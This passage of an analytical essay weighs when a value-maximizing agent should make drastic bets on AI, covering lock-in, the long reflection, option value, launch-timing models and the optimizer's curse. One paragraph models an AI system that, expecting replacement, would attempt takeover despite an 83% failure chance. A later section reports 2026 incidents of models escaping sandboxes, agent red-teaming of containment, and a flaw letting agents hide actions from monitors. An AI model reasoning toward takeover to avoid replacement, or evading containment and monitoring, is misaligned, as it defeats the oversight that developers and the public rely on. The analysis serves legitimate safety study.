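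The main mechanism depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), part of the *Better Futures* series, illustrates it with a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The power first builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. Finally, it reloads the original from time to time to check whether the working systems have drifted from their goals as they learned. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of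 Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

Digital error correction can preserve a set of weights almost perfectly for millions of years. The weak point is that a system has to learn in order to act, and learning may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could refer important decisions to freshly reset copies, or let many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote, so that random changes cancel out. If these remedies failed, it could keep its systems away from any line of thought that might change their goals, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

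Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid, and the argument about stable goals less certain. They are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more. These are untested judgements about what is possible. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that people will learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. If people fail at this and keep building more capable systems, the researchers think the likely alternative is rule by misaligned AI, which humans might be just as unable to reverse.

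Some of the lock-in mechanisms MacAskill describes don't depend on a constitution. A ruler who could live indefinitely as a digital mind would need no successor, and could staff the army and police with copies of himself. Rulers could also design new minds to approve of the regime, and would then hardly need surveillance. Ordinary people might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first division of space could last indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to all the star systems in the Milky Way and all the galaxies beyond it, so this division could come soon after an intelligence explosion.

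An arrangement can also become permanent in stages. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Society may therefore pass a point of no return before anyone has the technology to make an arrangement permanent, so an agent can take a drastic bet without recognizing it as one. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover, though he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

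A linear agent might also want permanence. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an actor whose value does not flatten as resources grow, and who does not discount the future, will mainly care that most of the resources in space are used well. Long-term stability is therefore critical to such an actor. A linear agent that was certain what the best future looked like would have a strong reason to fix it in place at the first opportunity, and would have reason to wait only if it might be wrong.

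### The long reflection and viatopia

A linear agent has a great deal to learn about what is good, as well as about whether AI is safe. If the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, then choosing the wrong use loses most of the possible value. Suppose ten uses of the universe are equally likely to be the best, and the other nine are worth almost nothing. An agent that picks one today has a 10% chance of choosing the best. If reflection raised that chance to just 20%, the agent should be willing to lose up to half of the possible value through delay.

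The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity that includes such learning. According to *What is existential security?*, humanity first reaches a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, then undertakes the long reflection, and finally achieves its potential. MacAskill also promoted the long reflection. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* describes his version as a period in which humanity avoids irreversible decisions while it works out what it should do. He spoke of tens of thousands of years in which people would not try to settle the stars.

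A linear agent could endorse this plan because it gives up none of the best outcomes. But the plan assumes that reflection tends towards the truth, and a society could instead spend ten thousand years becoming more certain of a mistake. Ord notes in *The precipice* that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, and that it counts for more where people encourage rigorous debate.

The economist Robin Hanson calls the long reflection a spectacularly bad idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), which collects proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. One reply, in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, attributes the dispute to a difference in values, saying that Hanson has no strong interest in making the long-term future good by current values. If that is right, valuing outcomes linearly is not enough for an agent to support a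 long reflection, because the agent must also expect the reflection to serve what it cares about.

MacAskill now prefers a more general goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia, an intermediate state from which society can steer towards a near-best future. He compares it to higher ground that lost travellers should head for even if they don't know where they will go next. His provisional list of its features includes low risk, open options, material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing an ideal society in advance, which has a poor record, and with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives little guidance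 when many huge problems arrive together.

A note to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best feasible outcome is worth 1, a society with a 60% chance of a near-best future worth 0.9, and otherwise a future worth nothing, has an expected value of 0.54 and qualifies. If it also had a 10% chance of a future worth −1, its expected value would fall to 0.44 and it would not qualify.

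Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia is worth so little to a linear agent that the agent would trade it for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. But if the same agent lived in the society worth 0.54, it should refuse any gamble between the best feasible future and extinction unless the chance of the best future was above 54%. Life in the two societies might look much the same for a century, and the difference in value comes entirely from what can happen afterwards.

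Defining such a society does not show that it is achievable. MacAskill suggests that the reflection might not need to last very long, because superintelligent AI could do so much thinking so quickly. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have neglected many of the classic arguments for markets and democracy. Using viatopia and the long reflection as its two cases, it argues that tools from economics, political science and law tend to make bad futures look less likely and some proposed interventions look more complicated. If existing institutions already correct their mistakes well, a specially designed period of reflection would add less.

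### Whether later deciders would use the option

The main objection to relying on later deciders comes from a debate about human extinction. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good still want to prevent extinction, because they expect later generations to know more and to be able to stop, or stay out of space, if the future looks bad. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* replies that the people in a terrible future are very unlikely to have both the ability and the motivation to stop it, because if they did, the future would probably not be so terrible.

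In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe what later decision-makers would need to refrain from settling space if settling it would do harm. They would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to be unselfish enough to act on moral reasons, possibly against strong economic incentives, and coordinated enough that no single group went ahead anyway. A little progress on each of these is not enough, because the option to refrain has value only once the decision-makers pass a threshold, which may be high. People who passed it would probably have settled space fairly decently anyway.

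They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose there is an even chance that the future belongs to good actors or to indifferent ones, and an even chance that careful reflection would lead us to a view focused on preventing suffering or to a more balanced view. The value of settling space is then:

| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can stop |
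| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the option to stop raises the expected value from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If indifferent actors also stopped whenever settlement was bad, the gain would be 28.75. More than nine tenths of the possible benefit is therefore lost because indifferent actors don't use the option.

In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the value of the future has a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, and find an option value of 0.07. If that value were normally distributed around zero and deciders always stopped a bad future, the option value would be about 0.22. The model's inputs are guesses, but its result is a useful reason to doubt that survival alone preserves most of what matters.

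*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who makes the same objection for views that prioritize preventing suffering. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return, and little from decisions people make after years of careful thought. He still grants that option value matters, and that it is highly relevant for someone who gives substantial weight to views focused on achieving good outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted there, adds that even well-meaning people may lose the ability to coordinate if they settle distant parts of space before they have reflected. A commenter imagines paperclip-making AI systems that hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, in which case the systems would learn something and act on it, but nobody else would benefit.

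Another commenter complains that the post's title is too broad, since the objection applies to extinction and not to keeping options open in general. In the extinction debate, the later decision is whether to go extinct. But an agent that delays a drastic bet on AI mostly wants its successors to go ahead with a better plan, and well-motivated successors are the ones who would do that. The objection is therefore weaker against an agent that thinks most of the value at stake lies in very good futures than against one that mainly fears very bad ones.

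How good the successors must be depends on what the others would do. In the earlier example with two bold plans, exactly one of which will succeed, choosing now is worth 0.5. Waiting for certain knowledge is worth 0.95 if the agent makes the later choice itself. Let r be the chance that the later deciders use the knowledge as the agent would.

| What the other deciders would do | Expected value of waiting | Waiting is better if r exceeds |
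|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the two plans at random | 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5r) | 5% |
| Produce something worthless | 0.95r | 53% |
| Produce something as bad as success is good | 0.95 × (2r − 1) | 76% |

Deciders who ignore the evidence barely weaken the case for waiting, because they would choose no worse than the agent would today, but deciders with other aims can defeat it. However, the last two rows assume that the agent can keep such people from taking control by betting now. If they would take control later whatever the agent did, the bet would lose value for the same reason, and waiting could still be better.

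Wealth might also make later deciders well motivated. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers people whose utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves, y is spending on moral goods, f is concave and g is roughly linear. As they get richer, each extra unit spent on themselves adds less, so eventually even people with a weak preference for doing good spend nearly all additional resources on it. But some selfish desires may be linear too, such as a wish to live as long as possible or to collect as many galaxies as possible. Moral preferences can also be mistaken, and a very rich believer might build endless temples. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. So wealth gives people with good motives more power to act on them, but it doesn't create those motives. Groups with different aims may still gain from trade, though a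 single dictator would have nobody to trade with.

The agent can influence r as well as estimate it. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends spreading power among the institutions likely to govern AGI, encouraging moral reflection before any lock-in, and keeping ideologues and would-be dictators from designing lasting institutions. For a linear agent, this work can be worth more than a longer delay. In the middle row of the table, raising r from 50% to 60% adds 0.095 to the value of waiting, nearly twice the amount by which the delay reduces the value of a certain success.

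### When caution becomes permanent

Someone has to enforce a pause, and they may not want to stop enforcing it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case where small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, lowering the value of the future by 5% at all later times. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has a value of 0.95. A linear agent should therefore refuse unless the government would remove a risk greater than 5%.

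A pause on AI that never ended would be a permanent settlement, and a linear agent has more to lose from it than an agent with bounded value. In the example with two bold plans, suppose the agent fully trusts the later deciders but there is a chance k that the pause becomes permanent. If the agent values a permanent pause at almost nothing, waiting is worth 0.95 × (1 − k), which beats betting now only if k is below about 47%. If the agent values it at 0.8, waiting is worth at least 0.76 however large k is.

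MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes reducing this risk with short, renewable commitments. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause for another month, and later for several, deciding each time with more information and better AI advice. A one-month pause is also far easier to obtain than one lasting decades, because the leading country might manage it alone without losing its lead. Similarly, a global convention could spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI, and adopt a temporary one for a year if it needed more time.

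Comments on the proposal identify two difficulties. People who favour rapid progress may oppose a short pause because they see it as the first step towards an indefinite one. And a series of temporary constitutions, each longer than the last, could itself slide gradually into lock-in. Such a series has the same form as lock-in escape velocity, and differs from it only if the people in charge at each renewal are still free to decide against it.

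Reauthorization clauses, which *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests for major international laws and treaties, address part of this problem. Under such a clause, an agreement lapses unless the parties renew it, so those who want to keep it must win support for it each time. But the clause works only if the parties can enforce it. If the pause has put all advanced chips and the surveillance of laboratories under one authority, that authority may be able to ignore the expiry date.

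Refusing all lasting institutions would not keep the future open either. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, society has only a 37% chance of remaining open for a thousand years. A long reflection would therefore need some durable protection against lock-in. They suggest it may be good for an institution to resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Building such an institution might require some of the techniques a dictator would use to preserve a regime.

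## What waiting costs a linear agent

Until humanity spreads into space, stars burn without anyone using their energy. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost as a result. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, contains 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, each second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If the stars powered computers running digital minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

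Bostrom concluded that a linear agent should put safety before speed, even though these numbers seem to give it an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down technology by only years or decades. A delay of that length therefore loses a tiny fraction of the possible value, whereas an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, loses nearly all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A rough check gives the same order of magnitude, since 10 million years is 1% of the resources' lifetime if they last a billion years.

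### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

Delay also puts whole galaxies out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so galaxies at the edge of our reach keep passing beyond the distance that even light sent from Earth could cover. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the region we can still affect, with its 20 billion or so galaxies, extends 16.5 billion light years in every direction. Its volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, which Ord gives as three galaxies. (A 5-billionth of 20 billion would be four, so the figures are evidently rounded.)

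A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable. These proportions hardly change if spacecraft travel well below the speed of light. They depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it.

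A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by at least one part in 5 billion. Ord adds that an equally small improvement in the speed of spacecraft, or in what civilization achieves in each galaxy, would also justify the delay. If this were the only loss from waiting, a linear agent would wait for almost any improvement.

### The best time to launch

The agent could also lose everything while it waits. Background risk is the yearly chance of losing the future from causes other than the AI decision under study, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If background risk is 0.1% a year, the agent loses 5 million times as much expected value to it as to the shrinking of the reachable universe.

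Binder (2021) set out a minimal model of the choice this creates. Suppose the agent can launch a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, at any time t. The launch fails with probability p(t), and failure loses everything. Safety research lowers p(t) as time passes. If background risk is h a year, the chance of surviving until t is exp(−ht), and the agent should choose t to maximize

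exp(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h.

The left side is the proportional rate at which the chance of a successful launch is rising. While that rate is above h, the agent gains more from another year of safety work than it loses to background risk, so it should wait. It should launch when the rate falls to h.

Suppose the failure probability starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, so that p(t) = 0.2 exp(−0.1t). An agent that launches at once succeeds 80% of the time. The best delay depends heavily on background risk:

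| Background risk per year | Best delay | Failure probability at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2.5% | None | 20% | 80% |

Adding Ord's yearly loss of galaxies to a background risk of 0.1% would shorten the 30-year delay by about a minute.

More generally, if the background risk is h and the failure probability falls at a constant rate r, the agent should launch once the failure probability reaches h / (h + r). This threshold does not depend on the initial risk, but a higher initial risk means a longer wait, with each doubling adding about seven years in this example. Very slow and very fast safety progress both shorten the wait. With a background risk of 0.1%, the best delay is about 79 years when r is 1% a year, and about five years when r is 100%. If r is below 0.4%, the agent should not wait, because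 safety work improves the odds too slowly to make up for the background risk.

The agent should wait longer if failure has negative value instead of zero. If failure is as bad as success is good, and a catastrophe from other causes still counts as zero, the agent should wait about seven years longer in each row of the table, including the last, where it previously had no reason to wait.

The rule also assumes that the agent does not care when good things happen, but an agent can value outcomes linearly and still prefer them sooner. If it discounts future value at 3% a year, it must add 3% to h, and in this example it should then launch at once.

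Linear agents also differ in the h they face. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war may regard its own destruction as the loss of everything, and put that risk at 1% a year when the risk to humanity is only 0.1%. It would then launch at a failure probability of 9% instead of 1%. An AI system with its own aims may have even less reason to wait. If it expects a newer model to replace it soon, h might be 50% a year. If cooperating with its developers also offered it nothing, then under the rule it would attempt a takeover even with an 83% chance of failure.

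### People alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die a day and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence. If medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

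Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and a launch kills everyone with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so it does at any risk below about 97%. This is the linear break-even formula again, with the safe outcome worth about 3% as much as a successful launch. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

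When the launch can wait, Bostrom's calculation closely resembles the timing model, except that individual death replaces human extinction. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. The years people enjoy before the launch add little compared with 1,400 years. A background risk of 2.5% left no reason to wait in the earlier example, and Bostrom's formula gives a delay of only three and a half months.

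A linear agent that also counts future people can be much more patient. It regards each death as a loss, but a death before the launch does not prevent later generations from settling the galaxies, as extinction or something equally final would. *Astronomical Waste* drew this contrast earlier, arguing that someone who counts all possible people should put safety first, while someone who counts only existing people must also make sure that they live long enough to benefit. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis, which includes all possible future people, for later work, though he has since remarked that he may never write it.

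The table below compares the effect of counting future people with the effect of concave value. It uses results from the appendix to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a case where life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, people discount the future at 3% a year, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. In the concave column, additional years of good life count for less, to a degree typical of estimates from health economics. The last column applies the timing model to a linear agent that counts future people, does not discount, and faces a background risk of 0.1%.

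| Initial risk | Existing people, linear value | Existing people, concave value | Future people included, linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 16 years |
| 20% | No delay | 1.1 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 42 years |

Making value concave adds less than two years to any of these delays, while the change in the last column adds 16 to 31 years. That change also removes discounting, so the added delay can't be attributed to counting future people alone. But it shows that a linear agent that counts future people and does not discount can be far more patient than an agent with concave value.

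### A short pause late in development

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects moderate progress until researchers have a system capable enough to deploy. Progress would then be very rapid for weeks or months, because researchers could test the system and use it to help with their work. It would remain fast for about a year, slow down over several more years, and eventually become very slow.

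Under these assumptions, the best plan for existing people is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, even speeding up development is worthwhile, because researchers reach the productive period sooner.

An agent that counts future people has the same reason to pause late, but it would often pause for longer. Suppose the failure probability has fallen to 5% and the background risk is 0.1% a year. This agent should keep waiting as long as safety work removes at least about 2% of the remaining risk each year. An agent that counts only existing people, without discounting, should wait only if safety work removes at least about 37% a year.

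The patient agent also has less reason to hurry beforehand. Hurrying helps an agent that will launch while safety work is still unusually productive, because it replaces early years of slow safety progress with later years of fast progress. An agent that waits until the final, slow period would gain nothing by hurrying, because it would give up early years that are more productive than the final ones.

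A late pause is also hard to time. In issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark of Anthropic discusses Bostrom's paper and suggests that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, where a person who moves too early gets hurt and one who moves too late misses it. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell when a system has become dangerous. In that case the agent should begin its pause early, since at a background risk of 0.1% an unnecessary year of waiting reduces expected value only slightly.

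### Criticisms of Bostrom's model

Most critics object that Bostrom leaves out certain people and preferences. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that ordinary people care about future generations and would reject the risks the model accepts, even in return for a life of a thousand years. He also thinks nobody should take such risks without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. Haggstrom fears policymakers will treat Bostrom's paper as advice, while Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

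Bostrom has told other critics that he does not endorse this view all things considered. He regards concern for existing people as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. This is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but it gives someone who holds a different view no reason to follow the resulting launch dates.

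Even a modest concern for future people justifies a much longer wait. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In Bostrom's basic model, if the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people is after eight months, when the risk is still about 19%. With the 10% sacrifice, they could wait about 11 years and launch at a risk of 6%.

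The same commenter pointed out that the model treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 20% of people. For anyone who cares about future generations, the chance of extinction is worse, because if only a fifth of people died, the survivors could rebuild. Yet most people would call it an atrocity to sacrifice a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom replied that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and that he had not meant the 97% figure as an acceptable level of risk.

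Other critics asked why Bostrom gives so little attention in his model to alternatives, such as slowing ageing without superintelligence or preserving people's brains for later revival. He agrees that progress on either would lengthen the best delay for existing people, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that few people choose preservation. Some readers also found the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. He concedes this, but the figure hardly affects the timing. If life expectancy after the launch were unlimited, his formula would become that of the timing model with h at 2.5%, and the delay would fall from three and a half months to zero.

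### What makes waiting more expensive

The long delays in the timing model depend on a low background risk, which may rise as AI improves. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of general intelligence could make biological weapons easier to produce, allow attacks by huge swarms of drones, or provoke a major war. If such systems raised background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best delay in the example would fall from 30 years to eight. Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could help prevent.

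A rival may launch first, but how much this matters depends on what the rival would do. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of launching before the agent, and background risk is 0.1%. If the rival is as careful as the agent and would use the future equally well, the agent loses nothing by letting it go first. If the rival is less careful, or has aims the agent considers worthless, waiting becomes less attractive:

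| If the rival launches first | Agent's best delay |
|---|---|
| Same failure risk, equally good use of success | 30 years |
| Twice the failure risk, equally good use of success | 23 years |
| Worth nothing to the agent even if it succeeds | None |

In the middle row, a 10% yearly chance of a rival launch would remove any reason to wait. The agent gains from racing only if its own launch would be better than its rival's, and each side may believe that its own would be better. An agreement between them could make waiting worthwhile again if each could trust the other to keep it.

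A pause can also fail to make the launch safer, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Work might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. If a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and be unwilling to pause again when it would help.

How these risks compare depends on who pauses. A company that is ahead of its competitors can use up its lead on safety work without new regulation, and its pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, though it might exempt its own military. An international ban could prevent work from moving elsewhere, but it would be the hardest to end.

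Any pause may also become permanent. If a permanent pause is worth almost nothing to the agent, then in the example with a background risk of 0.1%, it should launch at once when the chance of a pause becoming permanent exceeds about 17%. With a background risk of 1%, the threshold is about 5%.

Finally, waiting has little value if researchers need more advanced models to make progress on safety. A ban on building such models would keep them in the earlier, slower period Bostrom describes, and they might eventually run out of useful work on weaker systems. The agent would then gain more from a pause that let researchers build and study a dangerous system under close control but stopped anyone from deploying it. That pause would work only if researchers could contain the system.

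### The pauses of 2026

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI explained the decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which referred to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

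In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

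OpenAI says that it fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding their activity from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February but did not release a new version until OpenAI reported the danger, so the pause also benefited other users of the software.

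This is good evidence that OpenAI found and repaired real weaknesses, but it comes mostly from the company itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, separately reported several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The repairs concern containment and do not show whether OpenAI's models became less inclined to escape. OpenAI used AI agents to find the flaws, which illustrates how safety research can depend on advanced models.

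At a background risk of 0.1% a year, delaying the eventual launch by the full 11 days lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.003%. For a linear agent that counts future people, the pause was therefore worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disastrous launch by about three in 100,000. The same delay is more serious for someone who counts only existing people, because almost 1.9 million people die in 11 days at the rate Bostrom cites.

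Other pauses and proposals are longer. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Haggstrom criticized an earlier essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for insisting that advancing AI capabilities was the only way forward. Amodei has since asked for "an extra year or two".

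In the example with a 20% initial risk, two more years of safety work would raise the overall chance of success from 80% to 83.5% if background risk is 0.1% a year, and to 82% if it is 1%. At 2.5%, the chance would fall to 79.5%. These figures assume that safety research steadily reduces the risk. If the two years of work did not make a launch any safer, the chance of success would fall by about 0.2 percentage points even at the lowest background risk.

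## Why the estimated value of an extreme plan is probably too high

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its probabilities and payoffs. In practice somebody has to estimate them, and an estimate of what superintelligence would do for the next billion years is far rougher than an estimate of what a one-month pause would do. Even if the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate from several will usually get less than it expected. If the estimates for extreme plans are the roughest, it will choose extreme plans too often.

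### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an agent has n plans with true values μ₁, …, μₙ. A plan's true value here is the expected value the agent would calculate with unlimited time and computing power, so it already allows for the chance that the plan fails. The agent knows only the estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero.

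The agent picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and a plan is more likely to rank highest if its value has been overestimated. The chosen plan therefore tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even though the estimates for all plans are not too high on average. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three plans are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimated values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An agent that takes the highest estimate at face value therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. The highest estimate tends to rise as the agent considers more plans, even if all of them are worth 0. With 30 such plans, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat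 It*.

The disappointment is smaller when the plans differ in true value, since its higher value often gives the best plan the highest estimate. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.21. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 and 0.05 for these cases. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) acknowledges that those figures were too low because of a mistake in their simulation. Their figure of 0.85 for three equal plans was correct.

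The curse does not depend on the normal distribution. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about the paper, gives a short proof. Let k be the plan the agent chooses and m the plan that is truly best. Then V_k is at least V_m, because the agent chose k, and μ_k is at most μ_m, because m is best. It follows that

μ_k − V_k ≤ μ_m − V_m.

The right side averages zero because the estimate for m is unbiased. The left side, the agent's surprise on learning the truth, must therefore average zero or less. It averages less than zero whenever the agent has some chance of choosing the wrong plan.

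An agent choosing among three worthless plans gets less than it expected but loses nothing by its choice, since it could not have done better. It can lose a lot if it also has a safe alternative whose value it knows. Suppose that alternative is worth exactly 0.5. The highest of the three estimates exceeds 0.5 about 67% of the time, and each time the agent picks a worthless plan and gives up 0.5. With 30 worthless plans, it almost always makes this mistake.

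### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent expected of such plans beforehand. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate did something similar in 2011, when it treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70 and ranks higher, because three reviews are weak evidence that a beer is exceptional.

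For plans, the agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how good it expects plans of a certain kind to be before it analyses any particular one. If both the prior and the estimate's error follow normal distributions, the expected value after the analysis is

posterior mean = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean).

The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight the estimate deserves. If the estimate is very precise, the fraction is close to 1 and the agent can take the estimate almost literally. If the estimate is very noisy, the fraction is close to 0 and the agent should stay near its prior. This adjustment is called shrinkage.

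Suppose an agent estimates the value of a cautious plan at 1 and the value of an extreme plan at 3. The estimate for the extreme plan is six times as noisy, and the prior mean is 0 for both.

| Plan | Prior standard deviation | Estimate | Error standard deviation | Weight on estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extreme | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
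| Extreme, with a wider prior | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the first two rows, the agent expects both plans to come from a population in which values seldom differ from 0 by more than 2. An estimate of 3 with an error of 3 is then mostly noise, so the cautious plan now ranks higher. In the last row, the agent believes that extreme plans vary widely in value. This makes an estimate of 3 quite plausible, and the extreme plan ranks higher again. The ranking changes at a prior standard deviation of about 1.8.

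If the prior is right, an agent that ranks plans by their posterior means is not disappointed on average, because a plan's posterior mean is the average true value of plans with that estimate. No other rule for choosing among the plans on the same evidence has a higher expected value. But if the prior is wider than the real spread of values, the agent corrects its estimates too little and some of the disappointment remains.

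### Why this is not risk aversion

Shrinkage adjusts for noise in the estimate, not variance in the outcome. The outcome of the earlier coin toss for $100 varies widely, but the agent knows its expected value almost exactly, so shrinkage barely changes it. Buying a sealed crate after a glance at the label has no variance in outcome, because the contents are already fixed, but the agent's estimate of their value may need a large correction.

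An agent with linear value therefore has as much reason to shrink its estimates as an agent with concave value, because it wants the highest expected value and the raw estimate is not the expected value.

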